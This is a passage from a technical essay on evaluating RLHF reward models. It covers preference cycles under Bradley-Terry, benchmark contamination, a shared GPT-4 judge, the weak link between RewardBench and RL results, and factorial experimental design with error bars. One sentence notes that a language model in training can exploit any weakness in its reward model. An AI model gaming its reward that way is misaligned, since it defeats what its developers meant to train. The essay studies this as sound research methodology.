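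Munos and colleagues show that, in this compromise, the best-fitting scores correctly predict each response's average win rate against the sampled responses but get individual matchups wrong where necessary. If all three responses are equally common, each wins half the time and all three scores are equal. Suppose instead that A makes up half of the sampled responses, and B and C a quarter each. Out of every 100 comparisons between different responses, 40 are between A and B, 40 between A and C, and 20 between B and C. C is now compared mostly with A, which it usually beats, so its overall win rate is 56%. B is also compared mostly with A but usually loses, so its win rate is 44%. A still wins half of its comparisons. Solving for the scores gives the second row of this table, and the other rows follow in the same way.

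| Sampled responses | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| Half are A | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | C, A, B |
| Half are B | 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 | A, B, C |
| Half are C | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | B, C, A |

The same three people, with the same opinions, can therefore produce three different rankings. When half the responses are A, the model predicts that C beats B 58% of the time, although two-thirds of people prefer B. Best-of-N would then wrongly choose C over B.

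A model trained by regression on the ratings, if free to give each response its own score, would score each of the three at its average rating, 5, however often it appeared. Regression and Bradley-Terry would then agree on a dataset where the three responses appear equally often and disagree on the others, so the result of comparing the two losses could depend on how someone collected the responses.

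Munos and colleagues propose training a model that reads both responses and predicts which one people prefer. It can represent cyclic preferences, and its predictions depend much less on how often each response appears. Their proof also applies to preferences without cycles, as long as no set of scores fits them exactly. But the proof assumes a model that can give each response any score, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is in a real reward model, which has to generalise from one pair per prompt.

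Changing the loss can have the same effect as changing the sample. Suppose the three responses are equally common, but annotators label every preference involving A "better" and every preference between B and C "slightly better". Regular Bradley-Terry ignores these labels and gives a three-way tie. Scaled Bradley-Terry counts the comparisons involving A twice, which is equivalent to making A half of the sample, and ranks the responses C, A, B. If the preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly, both losses would give the same scores.

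## Can a benchmark gain be mistaken for a data or method effect?

Yes, and the best-known cause is overlap between training prompts and the benchmark, though this overlap seems to have had little effect on scores. The distortion is probably larger when the same language model labels both the training pairs and the test. Even a real benchmark gain may not help when developers use the reward model. In one controlled comparison, the dataset with the higher benchmark score gave worse results in practice.

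### Overlapping prompts

While the developers were preparing *Skywork-Reward*, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 prompts in their 80K dataset might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, one of the synthetic sources. Llama 3.1 405B generated them with the Magpie method, which gives a chat model only the text that precedes a user's message and lets it write the message. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama had trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them.

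The team's script flags any prompt that shares seven or more consecutive tokens with a benchmark prompt. The table includes Nectar, another widely used preference dataset.

| Training data | Flagged training prompts | Benchmark prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.2 | 445 | 460 |

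For version 0.2, the developers removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra, leaving about 77,000. This cut flagged training prompts by 92%, but matched benchmark prompts by only a third. They then retrained both models.

| Change after removal | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.6 | −1.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.5 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

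If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them. The developers suggest the removed pairs may have expressed preferences unlike those in RewardBench. They also removed every pair with a match, and the results were almost identical.

Overlapping prompts may matter little because each RewardBench task is to pick the better of two particular responses. A training pair with the same prompt has different responses, so memorising it doesn't reveal the answer. Wang and colleagues make this point about the 42 flagged prompts in their own data. Many of those matched only because of a common template, such as "I want you to act as a novelist". Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter, which required a run of 13 matching tokens, and still found that about 23% of the flagged samples were false positives.

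Still, the retraining experiment is too crude to show that contamination had no effect. The developers used a validation set to decide when to stop training the new models, and they don't mention doing so for the originals. Removing 5,000 pairs from a single synthetic source is also a form of curation, so a better mix of data could have hidden a small loss from decontamination. The changes are also small enough to be noise. It's unlikely that removing 42 prompts really lowers the score by 0.4 points, as it seemed to for Wang and colleagues, while removing 5,000 pairs raises it by half a point.

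Results on other benchmarks are also inconclusive. In Liu and colleagues' results, the decontaminated 27B model has a slightly higher average over seven benchmarks than the original, while the decontaminated 8B model has a slightly lower one. The 8B model's decline comes entirely from RM-Bench, where its score fell from 71.8 to 64.7; both versions average 69.9 on the other six benchmarks. The 64.7 is doubtful because Yu and colleagues report a much higher score for the same model.

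Contamination can't explain the Skywork set's lead over Preference 700K on RewardBench, because the lead on Llama grew from 5.6 points to 6.2 after the overlapping prompts were removed. Preference 700K also matches more of the benchmark's prompts, although flagged prompts make up a smaller share of that dataset than of the Skywork set.

Data can also fit a benchmark too closely without sharing any prompts with it, if developers keep whichever version of the data produces the best score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they had not tuned for either benchmark. They suggest that other developers may have optimised for the original RewardBench.

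The same doubt applies to the Skywork developers' unreleased models. Adding 20,000 pairs from previously discarded Magpie data to the refined set of 66,000 raised the scores further, to 95.5 for Llama and 96.8 for Gemma. Removing duplicate prompts would not show whether that gain is real.

### When the training data and the test share a judge

The best model from HelpSteer2-Preference and the first Skywork 27B model score almost the same on RewardBench overall, but the Skywork model leads by 91.4 to 85.7 on the Chat Hard category. Wang and colleagues broke that category down by who decided the correct answers. Most Chat Hard tasks come from LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows an instruction.

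| Chat Hard subset | Source of labels | HelpSteer2-Preference | Skywork 27B | Skywork's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1.0 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.8 |
| LLMBar Manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 10.8 |

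Some of these subsets are small, so a large percentage difference can come from a few tasks. Given the subset sizes in Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench paper, the Skywork model gets 26 more tasks right than the other model, and 23 of those 26 have GPT-4 labels.

HelpSteer2-Preference has human labels, while the Skywork set includes OffsetBias, which GPT-4 labelled. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model may therefore be better at predicting GPT-4's judgements. The LLMBar and MT-Bench papers had also noted that their tasks tend to favour models trained on GPT-4 data.

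This could look like better data. Suppose people and GPT-4 disagree on 15 of 100 test pairs. One reward model has learned to copy people's choices perfectly, and another to copy GPT-4's.

| Source of the test labels | Model that copies people | Model that copies GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 100 |

If the two models had the same base model and loss, a researcher using only the GPT-4 labels would conclude that the second dataset was 15 points better, while one using people's labels would conclude that the first was better. This can happen only if GPT-4 disagrees with people in consistent ways, because a model couldn't learn to predict random disagreements.

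The Skywork model is a less extreme case because it also does slightly better on the tasks with human labels. A shared judge could explain why its lead is so large, but not why it leads at all. GPT labels alone don't guarantee a high Chat Hard score. More than half of the labels in Preference 700K came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, yet the models trained on it did far worse in that category.

OffsetBias may also teach the useful skill of spotting errors in polished responses, and the GPT-4-labelled subsets may contain more such errors. Having people relabel those subsets would help show how much of the lead comes from the shared judge.

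The Tulu pairs' advantage over the Skywork pairs on RewardBench 2's factuality tasks may also come partly from GPT-4o's role in both datasets, since it labelled the Tulu pairs and helped decide which responses in those tasks were accurate. Malik and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check those decisions and discarded the roughly 30% of tasks on which the two models disagreed. This reduces the influence of biases specific to GPT-4o, but not of biases the two models share.

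Because most benchmark labels come from language models or automatic methods, Liu and colleagues also compared their reward models with human judgements. Their 8B Llama model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests the model learned more than the preferences of the language models that labelled most of its training data. But the test was internal, and its annotators may have followed the same guidelines as those who checked the training pairs.

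### Do higher RewardBench scores carry over to other benchmarks?

Liu and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their average scores on seven newer benchmarks. The two were positively correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, the averages sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same.

For example, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 scores 93.1 on RewardBench, while FsfairX, an older model of similar size trained on Preference 700K, scores 84.7. On the six other benchmarks for which Liu and colleagues list scores, QRM averages 64.1 and FsfairX 64.6. A reader who saw only the RewardBench scores could credit QRM's data and modified loss with an improvement of more than eight points that does not appear in the average of the other benchmarks.

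Disagreement between benchmarks doesn't reveal which of them is right. For that, researchers have to put the reward models to use.

### Reward models in use

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They sampled 16 responses from Llama to each of 8,000 prompts and had each reward model score them. Each reward model's highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly selected rank that was the same for every reward model. They then trained Llama on each set of pairs with DPO and entered the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models.

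The table shows the Arena scores after 12,190 votes, along with RewardBench scores from Liu and colleagues and, for Nemotron, from Wang and colleagues.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the trained Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | – | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | – | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 1189 |
| None (original Llama) | – | 1178 |
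| Skywork 8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 92.0 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The three reward models with the highest RewardBench scores in the table produced no measurable improvement over the original Llama. Across the seven reward models with both scores, the correlation between RewardBench and Arena scores is −0.85. Frick and colleagues also report a negative correlation among top models. The experiment covers only a few strong models, one language model and one training method, so it doesn't show that a higher RewardBench score makes a reward model worse in general.

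Frick and colleagues used these results to validate their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on human votes and another based on verifiably correct answers. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena results, and they report a correlation of 77% overall. That figure is probably optimistic, because they compared many measures using only nine reward models, and the votes in both PPE and the final test came from Chatbot Arena, as did most of the training prompts. Several of the researchers had also helped build the Athene models, which came first and second.

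A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the Arena results better than its average did. A language model in training can exploit any weakness in the reward model, so a new dataset that raises the average without fixing the weakest category may bring little benefit.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can disagree

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each one pick the best of 16 responses from a Tulu 3 8B model on maths, code, knowledge and instruction-following tasks. The results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among leading models alone.

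They then used 17 reward models to train the Tulu language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model's average score was 54.1 before this training. Nine of the reward models shared its lineage, had been trained on the same kind of prompts and had reasonable RewardBench 2 scores, from 49.8 to 68.7. All nine raised the language model's score to between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best result came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on RewardBench 2.

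Much worse reward models did produce worse language models. One that scored 42.0 on RewardBench 2 raised the language model's score to only 56.4, and one that scored 6.1 lowered it to 38.0. The benchmark could therefore identify bad reward models but not rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may have hidden some differences between the reward models.

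All three Llama-based reward models gave weak results in reinforcement learning. They had higher RewardBench 2 scores than the other 14 reward models, but none raised the language model's score above 56.4. Loosening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point did not remove the gap. Tulu and Llama Instruct both derive from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model, so even different fine-tuning of one base model can apparently cause a mismatch.

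Four of the reward models differ only in their preference data. All four started from the same Tulu model and trained for one epoch with the same loss and learning rate.

| Preference pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, first run | 78.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, second run | 78.7 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Both | 85.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

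Replacing the Tulu pairs with the Skywork pairs raises the RewardBench score by about 8 points and the RewardBench 2 score by about 6, but lowers the best-of-N result by about 4 points and the PPO result by 1 to 2. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs raises both benchmark scores by at least 7 points, but improves the best-of-N and PPO results by less than 1 point.

The Tulu pairs have an advantage here because some of their responses came from the same Tulu model and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu data. A developer training a different language model might get better results with the Skywork pairs. So in both the benchmarks and the practical tests, the better dataset may simply be the one that more closely resembles the test.

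### Which gains survive reinforcement learning?

The strongest evidence that a data gain can persist in reinforcement learning is Liu and colleagues' test of the old and new Skywork reward models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and a second language model, Qwen2.5 7B, and also tried reward models of other sizes. The table gives average scores on their four tests.

| Reward model used for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
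|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The two Llama 8B reward models differ mainly in their preference data, and the gain from one to the other is 9.3 points for Llama and 6.4 for Qwen. Their RewardBench scores differ by only 3.3 points, so RewardBench alone would have understated this gain.

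The best reward model for training Qwen was based on Llama, so a reward model from another family can work well. This limits Malik and colleagues' advice to match the reward model's lineage to the language model's. The Llama-based model may have worked well because the 26 million preference pairs used to train the new reward models cover responses from many language models, but the experiment doesn't test this.

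The comparison may favour the new reward models because the reinforcement-learning prompts came from the pool of preference data that Liu and colleagues assembled to train those models. Language models also score the responses in tests such as Arena Hard, so the problem of a shared judge applies here too.

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 code experiment largely avoids that problem, because running a program shows whether it works. The benefit of labels from verified tests carried through to the trained language model, although differences in the training problems may explain part of that benefit.

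There is less evidence for gains from the training objective. The closest case is Zhang and colleagues' joint training. Its advantage held up in reinforcement learning, but the method added ratings as well as a second loss. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 DPO test, a generative reward model had a small advantage, but the test compared finished models that also differed in their data and base models.

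Wang and colleagues' PPO experiment has the same limitation. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 58.6 on Arena Hard when trained with their best reward model, and 49.3 when trained with an older reward model based on HelpSteer2 ratings. The newer reward model had a newer base model, different labels and a different loss, and the language model trained with it also had a second round of PPO.

The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm mattered even more. When Wang and colleagues kept their best reward model but replaced PPO with a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, the Arena Hard score rose from 58.6 to 85.0. That 26.4-point gain is nearly three times the largest gain from better preference data in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so readers can learn very little about reward models from a comparison that also changes the algorithm.

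## What experiment would separate data effects from method effects?

A factorial design would separate data effects from method effects. Researchers would train a reward model with every combination of dataset and objective under study, repeat each combination with several random seeds, and test all the models on the same unseen tasks. The smallest version worth running would take 24 training runs, half of them for tuning.

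### Splitting a score into its parts

A factorial design treats each reward model's score as a sum:

score = overall mean + data effect + objective effect + interaction + noise

The data effect is how much a dataset raises or lowers the score, averaged over the objectives, and the objective effect is how much an objective raises or lowers it, averaged over the datasets. The interaction is how much a particular combination raises or lowers the score beyond those two effects. The noise is how much the score would change if someone repeated the training and testing.

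The scores in this example are invented.

| | Bradley-Terry | New loss | Gain from the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| Curated data | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| Gain from curation | +8 | +2 | |

Suppose one team compares raw and curated data using the Bradley-Terry loss and finds that curation adds 8 points. Another team compares Bradley-Terry with a new loss on the curated data and finds no difference. Together, the two studies suggest that only the data matter. But if the first team had used the new loss and the second team the raw data, they would have found gains of 2 points from curation and 6 from the new loss, and the loss would have looked three times as important as the data.

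With all four scores, we can see that, on average, curation adds 5 points and the new loss adds 3. The new loss's gain is 6 points smaller on curated data than on raw data, so the interaction is −6. A loss that tolerates labelling errors could produce this pattern, because it would help less once curation had removed the errors.

Some interactions between data and method appear only because of the scale used for the scores. Suppose curation halves a model's errors and a new loss also halves them. Starting from 80% accuracy, either change alone gives 90% and both together give 95%. The loss adds 10 points on raw data but only 5 on curated data, even though it halves the errors both times. Many reward models now score above 90 on RewardBench, so a study should report the percentage reduction in errors as well as the change in points.

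### The missing combinations in Skywork-Reward

*Skywork-Reward* compares datasets in one study and losses in another, both on Gemma 2 27B. Only one pairing of dataset and loss appears in both studies, the 80K set with Bradley-Terry.

| Preference data | Bradley-Terry | Seven other losses |
|---|---|---|
| 700K | 88.1 | Not trained |
| 378K | 92.6 | Not trained |
| 80K | 93.8 | 87.6 to 93.7 |

Three datasets and eight losses make 24 combinations, of which the developers report 10. Estimating how the effect of the loss depends on the dataset requires the other 14. We can't fill them in by assuming that the loss has the same effect on every dataset, because that is what the experiment would test. Under that assumption, focal loss would score 87.9 on the 700K set, because it scored 0.2 points below Bradley-Terry on the 80K set. But focal loss concentrates on pairs that the model orders wrongly,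 so it could do much worse on a dataset with more wrong labels. Sun and colleagues found such a dependence in their simulations, where the better loss changed as the error rate rose.

We also can't tell from the study whether data or losses matter more in general, because the range for each depends on which options were included. The best dataset beats the worst by 5.7 points, and the best loss beats the worst by 6.2 points, or by 1.5 without pointwise cross-entropy. Dropping the 700K set would cut the range for datasets to 1.2 points, and adding a dataset with random labels would raise it to more than 40.

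Ranges also tend to grow with the number of options. If seven losses were equally good and training noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would still score about 1.4 points higher than the worst on average. It's better to choose a few realistic options in advance and report the difference between each pair.

### What to hold fixed

A comparison of objectives should use the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues add that the labels must be good enough to reveal a difference. They cite earlier results in which Llama 3 70B reward models trained on any of three older datasets scored no more than 60% on Chat Hard, while those trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. On the older datasets, two objectives might look equivalent only because models could not learn much with either.

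Label information is harder to hold fixed because some objectives are designed to use more of it. For a loss such as scaled Bradley-Terry, researchers can also train a version with the preference strengths shuffled among pairs, much as Lin and colleagues did with soft targets.

When datasets differ in size, researchers can't equalise both the number of passes through the data and the number of updates. A model trained on 80,000 pairs would need nearly five passes to match the updates from one pass through 378,000, and might overfit. Researchers can avoid this problem and compare data quality by training on equal-sized subsets. To compare the full datasets, they should use validation data to choose the number of passes for each, as a developer would.

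The base model should be the same for every combination of dataset and objective. Ahrabian and colleagues found that the best objective varied with the base model, so results from one base model may not apply to others. Repeating the experiment with a base model from another family would test whether they do.

Each combination of dataset and objective needs its own tuning, with the same number of attempts. Using one learning rate for all of them can favour one objective. In Wang and colleagues' search, the best rate differed between objectives.

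| Objective | Best learning rate of the three |
|---|---|
| Five-attribute regression | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Helpfulness-only regression | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Margin and scaled Bradley-Terry | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The best learning rate for regular Bradley-Terry was the highest one tested, so an even higher rate might have worked better. That could explain some of the 1.2 points by which it trailed the scaled version. When the best setting is at the edge of the search range, researchers should extend the search.

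Researchers should also choose settings and checkpoints on validation data rather than on the final test set. Three learning rates with four checkpoints each give 12 chances to get a lucky score. If all 12 models were equally good and their scores had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score would overstate the model's quality by about 0.8 points on average. Checkpoints from the same run are related, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could still exceed the difference in scores between two losses. Lin and colleagues avoided choosing among checkpoints by always using the last one.

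### Controls for curation

Curation changes several things at once, and each needs its own control. The most basic control is a random subset of the original pool, equal in size to the curated set. Without it, we can't rule out that a benefit from filtering came from training on fewer pairs.

A random subset may not be enough, because filtering often changes the mix of sources. The Skywork developers' 80K set contains 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias. A random subset of the same size from their 378K collection would contain only about 1,800. Researchers can therefore add a random subset with the same number of pairs from each source as the curated set:

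| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random subset and full pool | Effect of size |
| Subset with matched sources and simple random subset | Effect of the source mix |
| Curated set and subset with matched sources | Effect of choosing particular pairs within each source |

Each random subset is only one possible draw, so researchers should draw a new one for each seed.

To test the effect of relabelling, researchers can train reward models on the same pairs with the old and new labels. Keeping the pairs the same matters because the choice of responses also affects label quality. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, the probability of a correct label is σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' true rewards and β represents the annotator's skill. With β = 1, annotators label a pair correctly 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 95% of the time if it is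 3. A dataset with more varied responses will therefore have cleaner labels even if the annotators are no better.

Researchers can test whether the experiment is sensitive to data quality by deliberately adding label errors. If they swap the labels on a share of the pairs and the score barely moves, the experiment may be too insensitive to detect a modest improvement in label quality. The share has to be large, since Shen and colleagues found little effect on accuracy until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. Random flips are also less realistic than Sun and colleagues' errors, which are more common on close pairs. A useful experiment would train every objective on both kinds of error separately, since a loss that is robust to one may not be robust to the other.

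When curation has many steps, testing every combination requires many training runs. Adding five improvements one after another, as He and colleagues did, takes only six runs including the baseline, but the gain measured for each improvement depends on the order. Testing all 32 combinations would remove that problem. A carefully chosen half of them would still give separate estimates of the five main effects and the ten interactions between two improvements, if interactions among three or more are negligible.

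### How much results vary between training runs

Two training runs with the same data, loss and settings can produce different reward models, because the seed determines the order of the data and the starting values of the scoring layer. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and scored the RewardBench responses with each. On a scale of 1 to 20, the ten scores for a typical chosen response had a standard deviation of about 2.

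Much of that variation is in the overall level of the scores, which does not affect rankings. The score gaps were more stable, with an average variance of 0.09 on Reasoning and 2.37 on Chat. The higher variance on Chat is another reason to be careful about Bradley-Terry's lead in the Skywork comparison, because that lead depends on Chat.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten models, each made by freezing Gemma 2B and training only a scoring layer of 2,048 weights. Fine-tuning the whole model leaves more to chance, so the models could differ more from one another.

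With ordinary labels, Lin and colleagues' three full Bradley-Terry reward models, each trained with a different seed, had accuracies of 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6%. Across their five objectives, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2 points. They also trained a second set of Bradley-Terry models with the same seeds and stated settings. One seed gave 74.6% in the first set and 74.9% in the second, so reusing a seed does not guarantee the same result.

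Wang, Donoway and Murfet's runs varied more, by 0.8 points, on the much smaller RewardBench 2. Outside reward modelling, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usually reported error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions.

Three seeds can show that noise exists but are too few to measure it well. The 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs goes from about half the estimate to six times it. If the noise is similar in every combination of data and method, researchers can pool the estimates. With four combinations and three seeds each, pooling narrows the interval to between 0.7 and 1.9 times the estimate.

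### The sampling error of a RewardBench score

Even a perfectly repeatable reward model has an uncertain score, because the benchmark contains only some of the questions that its creators could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

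Lambert and colleagues give the number of tasks in each RewardBench category. With the Skywork 27B model's accuracies, the errors are as follows.

| Category | Tasks | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.8 | 1.06 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 91.4 | 1.31 |
| Safety | 740 | 92.0 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 96.1 | 0.55 |
| Overall score | 2,985 | 93.8 | 0.51 |

The Reasoning figure weights the maths set (447 tasks) and the code set (984 tasks) equally, and assumes equal accuracy on both. The overall error is one quarter of the square root of the sum of the four squared errors, so the 95% confidence interval is about one point either side of the score.

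The code tasks are not fully independent, because they are 164 problems, each posed in six programming languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such groups, and found that clustering nearly doubled the standard error on a maths benchmark that repeats its questions in different languages. Clustering matters less here, because the overall standard error would rise only from 0.51 to 0.54 even if a model always got all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong.

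For two models with independent errors of this size, the standard error of the difference is 0.72, so they need to differ by about 1.4 points to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level. Five of the seven alternatives in the Skywork comparison are within 0.9 points of Bradley-Terry. Margin MSE is 1.5 points behind, which is borderline because its score has a larger error. Only pointwise cross-entropy is clearly different. The 1.2-point gain from filtering the 378K set is also below the threshold, while the 5.7-point gap between the 700K and 80K sets is well above it.

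### Comparing models on the same questions

The 1.4-point threshold is too strict when both models answer the same questions, because they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. With r as the correlation between the two models' results, this is equivalent to:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

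With two errors of 0.51 and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.51 instead of 0.72, and the threshold falls to 1.0 point.

When each answer is marked right or wrong, only the questions on which two models disagree affect the difference between their scores. Suppose model A scores 94% on 1,000 questions and model B scores 93%. If A alone is right on 20 questions and B alone on 10, the standard error of the difference is 0.55 points. If those numbers are 50 and 40, it is 0.95 points, even with the same scores. Published averages don't show which case applies, so researchers should release each model's result on every question.

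In one comparison, the averages are enough to rule out a significant difference at the 5% level. On Chat, Bradley-Terry beats its temperature version by about five tasks. The evidence would be strongest if the models disagreed on exactly five tasks and Bradley-Terry won them all, but two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided 6.25% of the time.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions an experiment needs. A test needs about 3,900 independent questions, more than RewardBench has, for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two scalar models that disagree on 5% of questions. Testing generative reward models takes even more questions if their verdicts vary from one attempt to the next, but averaging several judgements per question reduces the error from this variation. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question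 to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

To find an interaction, researchers have to test the difference between effects directly. A loss may have a significant gain on one dataset and an insignificant one on another even though the two gains are nearly the same. Lin and colleagues tested these differences by resampling prompts and seeds together 50,000 times, and they widened their confidence intervals to allow for 30 comparisons. For example, the effect of uniform labels on sensitivity to edits differed between Bradley-Terry and NormBT by 6.4% of the average score gap, with an interval from 2.2% to 11.0%. Five of the ten pairs of objectives had a clear interaction of this kind. They had only three seeds to resample, so even these intervals may understate the variation between runs.

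*Skywork-Reward* compares seven alternative losses with one baseline. If all eight losses were equally good and the tests were independent, testing at the 5% level would give a 30% chance of at least one false positive. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons and handles paired and clustered results.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two checks that would also suit reward models. One compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be noise. The other includes a change known to have an effect, to confirm that the method can detect it. The paper also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. This matters for claims that a loss "makes no difference", because a small, noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect.

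### Choosing tests that don't favour one dataset

A dataset looks better when the test resembles it, so researchers should use several tests and pick them before training. No test should share a source with only one of the datasets. All the training data should go through the same filter for prompts that overlap with the tests, or decontamination becomes another difference between the datasets. Lin and colleagues instead filtered the test, removing 2,245 of 24,806 pairs because their prompts also appeared in the training, validation or earlier test data. RewardBench 2 is a reasonable outside test because Malik and colleagues used mostly unreleased prompts.

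The experiment should also check whether the reward models are useful in practice. Best-of-N takes the least compute. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because it needs no tuning and lets researchers reuse the same responses for every reward model. With PPO, they would have needed to train a separate language model for each of their 12,000 experimental set-ups. Maths and code problems with checkable answers are especially useful because no language model has to judge the responses.

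Since best-of-N ignores the size of the score gaps, a team with a larger budget could also run reinforcement learning. The team would use one reward model from each combination to train a separate copy of the same language model, with the same algorithm and settings.

### A minimal design

The smallest design tests one form of curation and one new loss on a single base model:

1. Remove overlapping prompts from a pool of preference pairs. Make a curated subset and, for each seed, a random subset of the same size with the same mix of sources.
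2. Choose Bradley-Terry and one other loss that needs no extra labels. This gives four combinations.
3. Try three learning rates for each combination, with one run each, and choose the best on a shared validation set with carefully checked labels. This takes 12 runs.
4. Train each combination with three new seeds at its chosen learning rate. This takes another 12 runs.
5. Test the 12 final models on at least two benchmarks and with best-of-N, and compare them question by question.

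The total is 24 training runs. The tuning runs don't count towards the results, because the winning runs may have been lucky.

The size of the effect this design can detect depends on how much results vary between runs. The table gives the smallest effect the design would detect about 80% of the time, without accounting for the benchmark's sampling error.

| Standard deviation between runs | Data or objective effect | Interaction |
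|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

An interaction must be twice as large as a main effect to be detected because its estimate combines the noise from two differences. The design would easily detect a 5-point benefit from curation, but it could miss the gains of one or two points reported for many new losses. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a one-point interaction would take about nine seeds per combination, or 48 runs including tuning.

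Wang and colleagues' 70B Bradley-Terry models each took 8 node-hours to train, with eight GPUs per node. At that rate, the 24 runs would take 192 node-hours with a dataset of about 7,000 pairs. An 8B base model should need about a ninth as much, or 22 node-hours. Both figures would rise in proportion to the number of pairs.

Adding a simple random subset as a third dataset, to measure the effect of the source mix, brings the total to 36 runs. Repeating the original four combinations on a second base model brings it to 48.
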